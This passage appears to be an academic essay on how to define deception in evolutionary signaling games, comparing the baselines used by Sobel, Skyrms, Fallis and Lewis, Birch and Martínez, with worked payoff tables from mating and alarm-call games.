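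Under Sobel's definition, the hostile witness clearly deceives the seeker. "North" would have led the seeker to assign a probability of 2/3 to north and 1/3 to south. The seeker's actual beliefs after "south" are an equal mixture of those beliefs and certainty that the object is south. This result doesn't depend on a choice between the log and Brier rules. Signal 1 of the mixed code is also deceptive in state 2 under this definition, because an amphibious female could have sent signal 2 and raised the probability of her true type to 7/9.

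In the pooling code, whether signal 1 is deceptive in state 2 depends on which messages are available. If signals 1 and 2 are the only ones, it is not deceptive, since signal 2 would rule out the true state. If females could also send a signal that males would take to mean "amphibious", sending signal 1 instead would be deceptive. Even silence can be deceptive. Suppose that males who receive no signal keep their prior of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If an amphibious female stays silent when she could have sent signal 1, the male's beliefs are a mixture of those he would have held after signal 1 and the false belief that she is purely aquatic.

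Sobel rejects the prior as the benchmark for two reasons. A message could then count as deceptive even if the receiver's beliefs would have been the same after any message. A sender could also be unable to avoid deceiving, though only out of equilibrium. Under Sobel's definition, a sender with finitely many messages can always avoid deceiving, and nobody can deceive a receiver who ignores all messages. However, the definition also makes partial disclosure deceptive whenever full disclosure was possible. Fallis and Lewis reject that result because they hold that keeping someone in the dark is not deceiving them.

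The definition doesn't include payoffs, so a doctor who softens a diagnosis to spare a patient may count as deceiving. Sobel uses a separate term, damage, for a message that gives the receiver a lower payoff than another message would have. A message can damage the receiver without deceiving him. If signals 1 and 2 of the pooling code are the only ones available, an amphibious female who sends signal 1 does not deceive the male. But signal 2 would have led him to the water, where his payoff would have been 10 instead of 8, so her choice of message damages him.

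Sobel also defines a stricter notion, strong deception, in which the beliefs after message n lie on a straight line between the beliefs after message m and certainty about the true state. If a strongly deceptive message leads to acts that are not best responses to the beliefs after n, it damages a receiver who responds optimally, whatever the receiver's preferences.

### A cost for deceiving

Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, build on Sobel's distinction between lying and deceiving and ask what happens when each has a cost to the sender. The state θ is now a number, such as the value of a firm. The sender observes s, which is θ plus some error, and sends a numerical report r. The available language is imperfect, so the literally correct report is s + x, where x is noise that the sender also observes. The receiver's estimate of the state after the report is P(r), and the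 sender's payoff is

P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − E[θ|s])².

The sender benefits when the receiver's estimate is high. The sender incurs a lying cost for departing from the literal report and a deception cost for any gap between the receiver's estimate and the sender's own, E[θ|s]. The parameters c and e set the size of the two costs.

Bertomeu and Cheynel credit this idea of deception to Sobel, but they compare the receiver's estimate with what the sender believes, rather than with the prior or with what another message would have produced. On average, the deception cost is proportional to how much learning s would reduce the receiver's uncertainty. A sender who merely withholds information therefore incurs a deception cost. An exaggeration that the receiver fully expects adds nothing to this cost, because the receiver subtracts it.

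In the linear equilibria that Bertomeu and Cheynel study, a higher lying cost reduces exaggeration but ties the report more closely to the imperfect language, so more noise reaches the receiver. A higher deception cost instead leads the sender to filter out the noise. The report becomes more informative, so the receiver relies on it more, which gives the sender more reason to exaggerate.

Suppose the state and the noise each have a variance of 1, the noise averages zero, the sender observes the state exactly, and c = 1. Raising e from 0 to 4 reduces the variance remaining after the report from 0.50 to 0.05 but increases the average exaggeration from 0.50 to 0.81. If c then falls to 0.01, the receiver learns the state almost perfectly, but the average exaggeration is close to 100.

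As the lying cost approaches zero, the reports reveal everything the sender knows, and the sender's total costs grow without limit. At exactly zero, the only linear equilibrium conveys no information. Bertomeu and Cheynel recommend a very high deception cost and a moderate lying cost to get nearly full revelation at the lowest cost to the sender. Nearly every report is then literally false, but almost none misleads the receiver.

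## What it means for the sender to benefit

The benefit condition is meant to show that a misleading signal is no accident, since selection or learning reinforces what benefits the sender. Behind it is the requirement that a definition distinguish deception from error, which Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, call the Error Condition.

Whether the condition achieves this depends on the baseline. *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* measures benefit by the rewards in the game, but a reward of 4 is a gain compared with 0 and a loss compared with 12. There are at least five possible baselines:

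- full information: the sender's payoff if the receiver knew the true state;
- no signal: the sender's payoff if the receiver acted on the prior;
- the best other signal: the highest payoff the sender could get from a different signal in that state;
- the state average: the sender's average payoff in that state, over all the signals it sends there;
- another full strategy: the expected payoff, over all states, of a different way of signaling.

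Skyrms measures the sender's benefit against what the sender would get if the receiver had full information. Fallis and Lewis agree that a deceptive signal must benefit the sender, but they argue that a definition using this baseline counts some accidents as deception and misses some real deception.

### A benefit that does not preserve the signal

Fallis and Lewis call the three-state game Game 1. Their Game 2 has only terrestrial and amphibious females, in equal numbers. The female's payoff again comes first.

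| | Act 1 (dry land) | Act 2 (water) | Act 3 (beach) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 (terrestrial) | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| State 2 (amphibious) | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

Suppose terrestrial females send signal 1 three-quarters of the time and signal 3 otherwise. Amphibious females send signals 1 and 2 three-eighths of the time each, and signal 3 otherwise. The male's best responses follow from Bayes' rule.

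| Signal | Probabilities after the signal | Male's best response | Male's expected payoff | Amphibious female's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2/3, 1/3) | dry land | 6.7 | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | water | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | (1/2, 1/2) | beach | 6 | 12 |

An amphibious female who sends signal 1 misleads the male, because the signal lowers the probability of her true type from 1/2 to 1/3. With only two states, this is misleading on every accuracy measure. If he knew her type, he would choose the water, where she would get 0 and he would get 10. Instead, she gets 4 and he gets 0, so she benefits at his expense on Skyrms's baseline.

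But signal 3 would give her 12 without misleading the male at all. The full-information baseline explains why she sends signal 1 rather than signal 2, which leads him to act as if he knew her type, but not why she sends signal 1 rather than signal 3.

A signal can spread in a given state if it earns more than the average payoff there, even if another signal earns more. Under the replicator dynamics, the signal's probability p in that state changes at a rate equal to p multiplied by the difference between its payoff and that average.

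The average in state 2 is 3/8 × 4 + 3/8 × 0 + 1/4 × 12 = 4.5. For signal 1, dp/dt is therefore 3/8 × (4 − 4.5), or about −0.19, so amphibious females send it less and less often. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the male may have been misled by accident, even though the signal meets Skyrms's conditions.

Fallis and Lewis also compare full strategies. The females' strategy earns them 8.3 on average. They would get 6 if every female revealed her type, and 12 if every female sent the same signal, because the male would then always choose the beach. The strategy is therefore an improvement for females who used to reveal their types, and in that case Fallis and Lewis accept that signal 1 could be deceptive. It is a mistake for females who used to reveal nothing.

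A good reason to consider full strategies is that signal 1 misleads only because of how females use it in both states. If all females always sent it, it would mislead nobody. Martínez similarly holds that an individual signal makes sense only as part of a whole code, and that the players care about the code.

However, under this comparison, losses in one state can count against a signal sent in another. In another example from Fallis and Lewis, terrestrial females in Game 2 send signal 1 four-fifths of the time and signal 2 otherwise, while amphibious females send each half the time. Males choose dry land after signal 1 and the water after signal 2. Signal 1 gives an amphibious female 4, twice her average of 2, so it spreads. Yet the strategy as a whole earns 5.8, less than the 6 from revealing everything, because terrestrial females who send signal 2 end up in the water and get nothing.

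### A signal that spreads without a benefit

Game 3 shows the opposite failure. It has three equally common types of female, but they can send only two signals.

| | Act 1 (dry land) | Act 2 (water) | Act 3 (beach) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 (terrestrial) | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| State 2 (amphibious) | 5, 0 | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |
| State 3 (purely aquatic) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Every female would like the male to know her type, since she would then get 10. With only two signals, at least two types must share one. Suppose terrestrial females initially send signal 1 and the others send signal 2. Males choose dry land after signal 1 and the beach after signal 2, so amphibious females get only 2.

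An amphibious female who sends signal 1 instead gets 5. Suppose that amphibious females come to do this two-sevenths of the time. After signal 1 the probabilities are (7/9, 2/9, 0), as in the mixed code, so the signal misleads the male about an amphibious female, but his best responses stay the same. The average payoff in state 2 is 2/7 × 5 + 5/7 × 2 ≈ 2.9. An amphibious female gets more than this by sending signal 1, so its use spreads. No other available signal would give her more.

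She does not benefit on Skyrms's baseline, because she gets 5 and would get 10 if the male knew her type, so his definition does not count the signal as deceptive. Fallis and Lewis consider it a clear case of deception because the signal misleads the male and selection favors sending it.

The deception is temporary. With these payoffs, dp/dt = 3p(1 − p), so amphibious females eventually send signal 1 all the time. The probabilities after signal 1 are then (1/2, 1/2, 0), which are more accurate than the prior. The signal stops misleading the male when p reaches one-half under the log rule, or about 0.73 under the Brier rule, but selection continues to favor it after that.

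### How the baselines compare

The next table applies the baselines to three cases in which an amphibious female sends signal 1 and the signal is misleading. The last three rows give averages over all types of female.

| | Mixed code | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her payoff from signal 1 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Full information | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| No signal | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Best other signal | 10 | 12 | 2 |
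| State average | 10 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Full strategy in use | 10 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Revealing every type | 4.7 | 6 | 10 |
| Revealing nothing | 4 | 12 | 4.7 |

Fallis and Lewis count the signal as deceptive in the mixed code and in Game 3, but not necessarily in Game 2. The no-signal baseline gives the same three results, but it fails as a repair in the further example from Game 2, where signal 1 spreads because its payoff of 4 exceeds the average of 2. If males received no signal, they would choose the beach and the amphibious female would get 12, so on the no-signal baseline she loses by sending a signal that selection favors. She might do better by staying silent, but selection cannot make silence more common until some females try it.

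The best-other-signal baseline does not work well for the mixed code, where signals 1 and 2 both give the sender 10. If a benefit must be a strict gain, she does not benefit from signal 1. If a tie is enough, a signal that makes no difference to her can count as beneficial.

Sobel also considers a receiver who knows the state, but asks whether the sender would then have chosen a different message. If so, the message is a charade, and a charade that is also deceptive is a bluff. A large bet on a poor hand in poker is a bluff, since nobody would make it against an opponent who could see the cards. In the mating games, signals are free, and a male who knew the female's type would ignore them. The female would then have no reason to prefer one signal to another, so none of the misleading signals in the table is a bluff in Sobel's sense.

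### Equilibrium or reinforcement

In place of Skyrms's baseline, Fallis and Lewis accept either of two explanations for why the misleading signal persists: the signal is part of an equilibrium, or the dynamics increase its use. The first applies to the mixed code and the second to Game 3. Neither applies to signal 1 in Game 2, because its use is declining and an amphibious female would do better to send signal 3 more often.

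They need both explanations, because under the log rule no misleading signal can have both at once. Bayes' rule gives

P(S|M) / P(S) = P(M|S) / P(M).

If M lowers the probability of the true state S, then P(S|M) < P(S), and by Bayes' theorem P(M|S) < P(M). P(M|S) is therefore below 1, so the sender sometimes sends another signal in S. At an equilibrium, every signal the sender uses in S gives the sender the same payoff there, since otherwise it would gain by dropping the worse ones. The payoff from M therefore equals the sender's average payoff in S, and the replicator dynamics do not increase the use of M.

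This makes equilibrium a weaker explanation than it first appears. In the mixed code, an amphibious female who always sent signal 2 would still get 10. Fallis and Lewis consider the objection that a population could equally have reached the pooling code, which misleads nobody. They answer that many equilibria of the game contain misleading signals. Suppose terrestrial females send signal 1 with probability x, amphibious females send it with probability y, and both otherwise send signal 2. The code is a misleading equilibrium whenever x and y lie between 1/5 and 4/5 and x is more than twice y.

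The number of such equilibria does not explain why a population would stay at one of them. In the mixed code, both signals give an amphibious female a payoff of 10, so selection does not oppose small changes in how often she sends each. If amphibious females sent signal 1 more often, their payoff would still be 10, but the signal would stop lowering the probability of their true type once y exceeded half of x. If they instead sent it less than about 19 percent of the time, while terrestrial females behaved as before, the male would take signal 1 as good evidence that a female is terrestrial and choose dry land, where amphibious females get nothing. Signal 2 would then be better for them, so selection would reduce their use of signal 1 further rather than restore it.

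The problem with reinforcement is that it can change while the signal's payoff stays the same. In Game 2, amphibious females at first shift toward signal 3. Terrestrial females get 12 from either signal 1 or signal 3, so selection does not change their behavior. Signal 3 therefore becomes evidence that a female is amphibious. Once amphibious females send it more than three-eighths of the time, the male's best response to it is the water, where these females get nothing. Signal 1 still earns them 4, so it is now their best signal.

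If males always adopt their new best response at once, amphibious females' use of signal 1 falls only from 37.5 to about 35 percent before rising. The signal keeps misleading males as its use rises, until nearly every female sends it and it carries almost no information. This does not contradict Fallis and Lewis, who claim only that signal 1 declines in codes close to the original one, but it means that the same misleading signal is an accident at one time and deceptive a little later.

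Fallis and Lewis admit that they have no necessary and sufficient condition for when a misleading signal is not accidental. A sender can benefit in several ways that need not occur together, and Fallis and Lewis claim only that many cases are clear.

### What a defender of Skyrms could reply

One reply is that Skyrms requires a deceptive signal to be sent "systematically", a word Fallis and Lewis omit when they restate his view. If a signal that selection is eliminating does not count as sent systematically, his definition already excludes signal 1 in Game 2. The benefit condition would then only have to test whether the sender benefits from the receiver's ignorance, and full information is a natural baseline for that.

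This reply does not help with Game 3. A signal must meet all of Skyrms's conditions to be deceptive, so a stricter reading of one condition cannot make a signal deceptive if it fails another. A defender would have to say that the amphibious female in Game 3 is not deceiving anyone. She would prefer the male to know her type, and she sends signal 1 only because she has no signal of her own. With a third signal, she would reveal her type and get 10.

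This is partly right, because a shortage of signals can force even a helpful sender to be ambiguous. Birch (2019) argues in *Altruistic Deception* that such senders may be doing the best they can and should not count as deceivers. But the female in Game 3 could be more helpful by sending signal 2, which would take the male to the beach, where each of them would get 2. Instead she sends signal 1, which gets her 5 and leaves him with nothing. The shortage explains why she cannot reveal her type, but not why she chooses the signal that misleads him.

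Skyrms's baseline is also easier to apply. A biologist only needs to know what the receiver would do with full information and what payoff each party would get. To apply the reinforcement test, the biologist also needs to know which other signals the senders use, how often they use them and the payoff from each one. Fallis and Lewis grant this advantage but compare relying on it to looking for lost keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. They also accept that Skyrms's baseline may give the right result in most cases, although someone would have to show this.

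### Benefits to relatives

Artiga and Paternotte imagine a case in which a misleading signal harms the sender but helps its relatives. A mutation lets some animals detect an elusive predator, and they warn their group with an existing alarm call for a different predator. The group flees in a way that suits the other predator but is still better than staying put, while the caller becomes easier for the elusive predator to spot.

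Whether the caller benefits depends on how one measures fitness. Classical fitness counts only the caller's own survival and reproduction, so the caller loses. Inclusive fitness also counts the caller's effects on relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. For example, if a call lowers the caller's fitness by 1 unit and raises that of a full sibling, whose relatedness is one-half, by 3 units, the caller's inclusive fitness rises by 3/2 − 1 = 0.5. Fallis and Lewis need a measure of this kind because they count benefits to the sender's genes.

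Birch warns that inclusive fitness is hard to calculate in signaling games without counting some effects twice. A payoff in these games depends on both players' strategies, so it cannot easily be divided into a part due to the sender and a part due to the receiver. The payoff tables above avoid the problem only because they omit how the players are related.

Birch's main example is the pied babbler, a bird of southern Africa. Adults give a purr call when they feed their young, who learn to associate it with food. Soon after the young leave the nest, adults also give the call without food just after an alarm, and the young follow them away from the predator. When the caller is a parent, saving the young adds to its reproductive success. Other adults in the group also give the call and may put themselves at risk for young that are not their own, but there is not enough evidence to say whether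 calling reduces their lifetime reproduction.

Birch considers a sender-benefit condition "too heavy-handed" and replaces it with two others. The sender must send the signal as part of a strategy, and selection must have maintained that strategy at least partly because of the payoffs from the receiver's response, whoever gets them. Artiga and Paternotte also drop the benefit condition. They require instead that the signal have the function of misinforming the receiver, meaning that it exists because it had this effect in the past. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte 2023) adds that a human utterance can get its function from the speaker's intention. This covers a lie told only once, which selection has had no chance to reinforce.

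These proposals explain a signal by its history, whereas the reinforcement test depends only on whether its use is now increasing. They can therefore give different results for a new signal. The first amphibious female in Game 3 to send signal 1 may do so because of a random mutation. Her signal already passes the reinforcement test, since she gets 5 instead of 2, but selection has not yet maintained it. Artiga and Paternotte would call it an error at that stage. They argue that a sudden mutation that makes part of a population misuse a signal produces a collective error, which becomes deception only once the signal spreads because it misinforms.

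## Whether the receiver must lose

Selection can preserve a misleading signal whether the receiver gains or loses from it, so evidence that selection preserves a signal does not settle whether deception must harm the receiver. Under Skyrms's last condition it must, because the sender has to benefit "at the expense of the receiver". This condition is redundant when the players' interests are strictly opposed, since any gain for the sender is a loss for the receiver. It matters when their interests partly coincide, as in the mating game.

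### Definitions with and without a receiver cost

Hauser, McWhirter, and Shea and colleagues also require that deception harm the receiver. So do the biologists Maynard Smith and Harper, whose definition Birch discusses. In their definition, animals give a signal in several circumstances, and it always produces the same response, which usually benefits the receiver. Deception occurs in another circumstance, where the response benefits the sender and harms the receiver. For example, a bird called the fork-tailed drongo gives false alarm calls that scare meerkats away from their prey, which it then steals. Fleeing helps a meerkat when there is a predator, but when the alarm is false, the meerkat loses its meal.

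Birch thinks that Maynard Smith and Harper need to require that the receiver lose, because their definition would otherwise cover any mutually beneficial signal that animals use in more than one circumstance. Requiring false content would also narrow the definition. But Birch agrees with Skyrms that animal signals have false propositional content only in special circumstances, whereas payoffs are available in every case. Birch therefore finds it puzzling that Shea and colleagues require both false content and a loss to the receiver.

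Searcy and Nowicki (2005) define deception without requiring the receiver to lose. On their definition, a signal is deceptive if the receiver's response benefits the sender and would be appropriate if the signal meant X, when X is not the case. Birch objects that this counts too many signals as deceptive. Fleeing would be appropriate if an alarm call meant that poachers were coming, but the call is not deceptive just because no poachers are coming.

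Fallis and Lewis give two reasons for leaving the receiver's loss out of the definition of deception. First, people often deceive others for the benefit of the person deceived, for example to spare them embarrassment or upsetting news. Second, a loss to the receiver does not help explain why the sender sends a misleading signal.

The second reason is correct about the sender, but the receiver's payoff affects how long the signal keeps working. If meerkats lost more from the drongo's false alarms than they gained from its true ones, learning or selection would favor ignoring its alarms. This is a reason to study the receiver's costs, though not necessarily to include them in the definition. The relevant cost is also the total over all uses of the signal, while Skyrms's condition concerns its use in a particular state.

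Skyrms suggests in a footnote that we could call deception "strong" when the receiver loses and "weak" when the receiver need not lose. Birch points out that weak deception would be very broad, because it would include every useful but ambiguous signal that systematically benefits the sender.

### Deceiving a receiver for its own good

Birch asks whether other animals do anything like lying out of kindness, as a person may do when telling a worried student that their essay is not the worst in the class. In biology, a behavior is altruistic if it reduces the actor's own survival or reproduction, increases another organism's, and persists under selection because of that benefit. A misleading signal that met these conditions would be altruistic deception. Birch calls deception cooperative if the receiver benefits and the sender loses nothing. A definition of deception that requires the receiver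 to lose excludes both kinds.

Birch objects that requiring the receiver to lose could hold back research. Biologists who accept this requirement have no reason to look for signals that work like the drongo's call but help the receiver. If they found one, they would probably describe it in other terms and overlook the similarity. Birch does not object that the requirement conflicts with ordinary usage, since biologists can define their technical terms as they like.

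In place of a cost, Birch requires that the sender exploit the way the receiver already responds. If the sender sends signal S in state X, this means that:

- S leads the receiver to perform some behavior B;
- the receiver performs B not because B benefits receivers in X, but because B benefits them in some other state X′, and S raises the probability of X′.

The meerkat flees from the drongo's call because fleeing helps when there is a predator. A receiver may also happen to benefit in X, as long as this benefit does not explain its response. Birch adds these conditions to the two on the sender's strategy described earlier.

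The pied babbler's purr call is Birch's test case. By 14 days old, nestlings associate the call with food. Raihani and Ridley found that nestlings respond more readily when hungry and learn the association faster if recordings of the call accompany each feeding. Birch concludes that a young bird follows the call away from a predator because it has learned to expect food, not because following the call has helped birds escape before.

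This conclusion is more secure for learning than for selection. Birch also holds that selection has maintained the adults' use of the call because it saves young birds. But every adult was once a fledgling, so predation would also have favored fledglings that readily followed the call. If so, escaping predators is part of why fledglings respond, and the second condition fails. Adults also give the call without food when they move between foraging sites, so it may mean little more than "come here".

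Birch has found no other convincing example, and even this one may be only cooperative, because the cost to the caller is uncertain. Examples may be scarce because biologists haven't been looking for them; Raihani and Ridley themselves do not use the word "deception" in print. The required conditions may also be unusual. The sender must know more than the receiver both about the situation and about how the receiver should respond to it in its own interest. Birch can imagine this between adults and their young, but hardly anywhere else.

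The signaling games discussed so far exclude this second kind of ignorance, because the receiver always chooses the act that is best for it given the probabilities. A receiver that knew the state could therefore never benefit from being misled. A fledgling might benefit, because it could know that a predator was near and still not know where to go.

### What the receiver's loss is relative to

Even when the receiver responds optimally, whether it loses depends on the baseline. The next table gives the payoffs in the three-state game, with the female's first. Its first row covers the pooling code, in which terrestrial and amphibious females share signal 1.

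| | State 1 (terrestrial) | State 2 (amphibious) | State 3 (purely aquatic) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling code | 10, 8 | 10, 8 | 10, 10 | 10, 8.67 |
| Full information | 2, 10 | 2, 10 | 10, 10 | 4.67, 10 |
| No signal | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 10 | 4, 6.67 |

On average, the male gets 1.33 less than he would with full information but 2 more than he would with no signal, so the supposed victim does better by responding to the signals than by ignoring them. The female's average payoff rises even more, from 4 to 10.

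The averages do not show that signal 1 affects the male differently depending on which type of female sends it. Without a signal, he would take every female to the water, so signal 1 raises his payoff by 8 when the sender is terrestrial but lowers it by 2 when she is amphibious. If signals 1 and 2 are the only ones available, only the amphibious female harms him under Sobel's test for damage as well.

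Shea and colleagues use a different baseline to work out what a signal means. According to Birch, their baseline in every state is the payoff the receiver can expect from its best act without a signal, which is 6.67 here. The male gets 8 from either type of female, so he does not lose by this standard.

As explained earlier, the receiver-cost condition is almost redundant with Skyrms's full-information baseline. It can exclude helpful but ambiguous signals only if the receiver can do better than the baseline. With the no-signal baseline, it would exclude half of Skyrms's own example, because the terrestrial female's signal would no longer count as deceptive.

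In the mixed code, terrestrial and amphibious females each sometimes send the other type's usual signal, and a misleading signal can help the receiver. A terrestrial female who sends signal 2 misleads the male as much as an amphibious female does by sending signal 1. But she sends him to the beach, where he gets 8, instead of to the water, where he would get nothing. The amphibious female's signal leaves him 2 worse off than no signal would. If deception requires a loss relative to no signal, only the amphibious female deceives him. But the reasons Fallis and Lewis give for calling her signal deceptive apply equally to the terrestrial female's.

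Birch's definition does not require the receiver to lose, but it depends on what the receiver's benefit is measured against. Under the pooling code, going to the beach is better for the male than failing to mate, whichever type of female he meets. If failing to mate is the baseline, both states explain why he goes there, and the amphibious female does not exploit him. Compared with going to the water, however, the beach benefits him only when the female is terrestrial. The amphibious female then exploits a response that exists because of terrestrial females, which is what Birch means by deception.

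### Sender and receiver as one channel

Martínez thinks it is a mistake to judge signals one at a time, because the players care about the whole code. The sender's and receiver's strategies together determine the probability of each act in each state, Pr(A|S). In information theory, the sender is an encoder and the receiver is a decoder, and they form a channel from states to acts. Martínez thinks they run this channel jointly, even when they want different things from it.

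To measure how well the channel serves a player, Martínez converts payoffs into distortions. If p is the player's payoff from an act in a state, and pmax and pmin are that player's highest and lowest payoffs in the game, the distortion is

d = (pmax − p) / (pmax − pmin).

The best outcome has a distortion of 0 and the worst a distortion of 1. In the mating game, both players' payoffs range from 0 to 10, so a payoff of 8 has a distortion of 0.2 and a payoff of 2 a distortion of 0.8. Under the pooling code, the female always gets 10, so her average distortion is 0. The male's is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or about 0.133.

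The rate of a code is the mutual information between states and acts, I(S;A). Under the pooling code, each state always leads to the same act, so the rate equals the uncertainty about which act will occur. The male goes to the beach two-thirds of the time and to the water otherwise, which gives

I(S;A) = −(2/3) log2(2/3) − (1/3) log2(1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits.

Claude Shannon's rate-distortion function gives the minimum information a channel needs to keep distortion below a given level. In Lewis's game with three equally likely states, avoiding all errors requires 1.58 bits. If an average distortion of two-thirds is acceptable, no information is needed, because the receiver can achieve this by always performing the same act.

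Lewis's players have the same payoffs and therefore the same distortions. For players with different interests, Martínez uses an idea from Richard Blahut, who in 1972 considered sending the same data to two users with different needs. Let D_S and D_R be the highest average distortions that the sender and receiver will accept. Then

R(D_S, D_R) = min I(S;A),

where the minimum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to acts in each state that meet both targets. The function depends only on the payoffs and the prior. It therefore describes the problem that the players face before they adopt any strategies, which the information content of a signal cannot do.

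In the mating game, no code reduces both players' distortions to zero. The best codes, where neither player can do better unless the other does worse, lie on a straight line between the pooling code and the receiver's best code. The pooling code gives the sender a distortion of 0 and the receiver 0.133. The receiver's best code, in which terrestrial females have their own signal and the other two types share one, gives the sender 0.533 and the receiver 0.

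Both codes at the ends of the line have a rate of 0.92 bits, and no achievable pair of targets in this game requires a higher rate. Martínez concludes that the problem with the pooling code, if there is any, is not that the sender provides too little information. This is true of the amount of information, but the pooling code separates purely aquatic females from the rest, whereas the male would prefer to know which females are terrestrial.

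### Fair codes with deceptive signals

Martínez names three points on the line that a fully cooperative team might choose as a fair compromise. The next table compares them with the codes at the two ends.

| Code | Female's distortion | Male's distortion | Female's average payoff | Male's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling code | 0 | 0.133 | 10 | 8.67 |
| Closest to zero distortion for both | 0.031 | 0.125 | 9.69 | 8.75 |
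| Equal distortion | 0.107 | 0.107 | 8.93 | 8.93 |
| Center of the line | 0.267 | 0.067 | 7.33 | 9.33 |
| Receiver's best code | 0.533 | 0 | 4.67 | 10 |

For the second row, Martínez gives distortions of 0.017 and 0.130, but the point in the table is slightly closer to zero. By Martínez's figures, the male's distortion under the pooling code is only 2.5 percent higher than at that compromise. With the corrected point, it is about 6 percent higher, which is still small.

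According to Martínez, all three compromises are deceptive on Skyrms's definition. Martínez works through a code for the center of the line:

| | Signal 1 (dry land) | Signal 2 (water) | Signal 3 (beach) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial females | 30% | 0 | 70% |
| Amphibious females | 0 | 70% | 30% |
| Purely aquatic females | 0 | 100% | 0 |

After signal 3, the probabilities of the three types are (0.7, 0.3, 0), and the male's best choice is the beach. An amphibious female who sends this signal lowers the probability of her true type from 0.33 to 0.30. Both players' payoffs are then the same as in the pooling code, so the signal meets all of Skyrms's conditions. It also misleads the male under the log, Brier and spherical rules, so replacing Skyrms's misinformation condition with an accuracy test does not remove the problem.

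Martínez writes that both players get the same return from this code, but the female averages 7.33 and the male 9.33. Each average is halfway between that player's best and worst results on the line. Martínez also calls signal 2 deceptive, although it leads the male to the water, where he would also take amphibious and purely aquatic females if he knew their types. The sender gains nothing from signal 2, so only signal 3 sent by an amphibious female counts as deceptive under Skyrms's test, which happens in one encounter in ten.

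Martínez objects to calling such signals manipulation when the players' overall arrangement is fair, but does not reject Skyrms's definition. Receivers also have power, because they can refuse to do what senders want. In the receiver's best code, the male never goes to the beach, and terrestrial and amphibious females get only 2 each. Martínez sees this as the mirror image of the pooling code, so either the male manipulates the female in this code, or neither player manipulates the other in either code.

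### Whether a fair code excuses each signal

A fair division of payoffs does not show that every signal used to achieve it is honest. Martínez's method for constructing codes shows that the same channel can work without deception. Suppose every female reveals her type, and the male takes terrestrial females to the beach 70 percent of the time and amphibious females 30 percent. Each act is then exactly as likely in each state as in the code above, and the average payoffs are the same. But here the male knowingly gives up part of his payoff, whereas in Martínez's version the amphibious female's signal leads him to do so, a difference that a description of only states and acts leaves out.

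Fairness does not require a misleading signal, even if the male always chooses what is best for himself. *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* by Zack Davis describes senders who sometimes distinguish the first two states and sometimes use a shared signal for both. If terrestrial and amphibious females each send the shared signal half the time, the average payoffs are again 7.33 and 9.33. The shared signal changes the probabilities exactly as signal 1 of the pooling code does, so by the accuracy test it does not mislead the male. This code has a rate of about 0.79 bits, compared with 0.74 for Martínez's code, which is close to the minimum for these payoffs. The misleading signal in Martínez's code therefore lowers the rate slightly but does not make the payoffs fairer.

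It is also unclear what would keep a fair code in place. In Martínez's example, a terrestrial female gets a payoff of 2 from signal 1 and 10 from signal 3, so selection would favor always sending signal 3. Martínez acknowledges that only the two ends of the line are equilibria. A cooperative team could design one of the compromises and keep to it, but a population would move away from it if each animal's own payoff determined what spreads. The comparison with a team therefore tells us little about whether senders in an evolved population are cooperating.

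Two of the three compromises also depend on how one scales the payoffs. Suppose the male had an unused fourth act that would give him −10. His payoffs would then range over 20 points instead of 10, which would halve all his distortions. The point of equal distortion would move to payoffs of about 9.4 for the female and 8.8 for the male, although nothing had changed in practice. The center of the line would stay where it is.

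Martínez's objection to the word "manipulation" is more convincing. A male who responds to the pooling code does better than one who ignores it, and the code as a whole does not exploit him. But a particular signal may still mislead him about a particular female. Martínez also makes the stronger claim that any manipulation by the sender in a fair code must be offset by an equal amount from the receiver. That claim requires a way of measuring manipulation, and Martínez provides only payoffs.

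Davis accepts much of Martínez's picture, in which nothing distinguishes a statement from a command at this level of description. Davis imagines a public health agency that advises people against buying face masks during a shortage so that doctors can have them. Viewed purely as a channel from states to acts, the agency is just getting people to do what it thinks best. It also sounds odd to call one signal in a shared code deceptive, as if a word could be wrong. Davis is still willing to call such a signal deceptive, because signals designed to reflect the state of the world differ from those designed to control what others do.

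Readers of the essay found further reasons to judge signals individually. One reader argues that the agency would lose credibility, and people would pay less attention to its next announcement. This argument extends Martínez's point about the receiver's power to withhold acts to repeated rounds. A policy that looks fair in a single round can leave both sides worse off later, so it may be worth punishing liars.

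Another reader suggests judging a signal against the way most senders use it. If most use it so that listeners do well by taking it at face value, the few who use it to control listeners' acts stand out. These deceivers depend on the others' honesty, and listeners must put up with being misled, trust everyone less, or spend effort identifying them.

This suggestion separates the codes that Martínez groups together. In Martínez's fair code, 70 percent of the females who send signal 3 are terrestrial, so an amphibious female who sends it benefits from looking like the majority. In the pooling code and the even split, half the senders of the shared signal are terrestrial and half are amphibious. Neither type has a majority to imitate, so a male who takes the signal at face value is not misled.

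## Whether deception can last at equilibrium

A deceiver who benefits from looking like the majority needs an honest majority to imitate. Immanuel Kant's argument against lying in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* starts from a similar thought. He argued that if everyone made false promises for personal gain, nobody would believe promises any more, so making a false one would be pointless.

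Can a code in a signaling game be an equilibrium if some, or even all, of its signals deceive the receiver?

### Universal deception

Michael Ruse and Elliott Sober had already pointed out that universal deception is not logically contradictory. Skyrms claimed that it can also be an equilibrium. His example is a modified version of the three-state game. As Fallis and Lewis describe it, every signal in this version eliminates one false state and thereby raises the probability of another.

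A symmetrical game with this property shows how it is possible. There are three equally likely states. For each state, one act gives the receiver 10 and the sender 2. For each pair of states, there is also a compromise act that gives the sender 10 and the receiver 8 in either of those two states. In any other state, an act gives both players nothing. The sender chooses at random between two signals in each state, with these probabilities:

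| | Signal A | Signal B | Signal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| State 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

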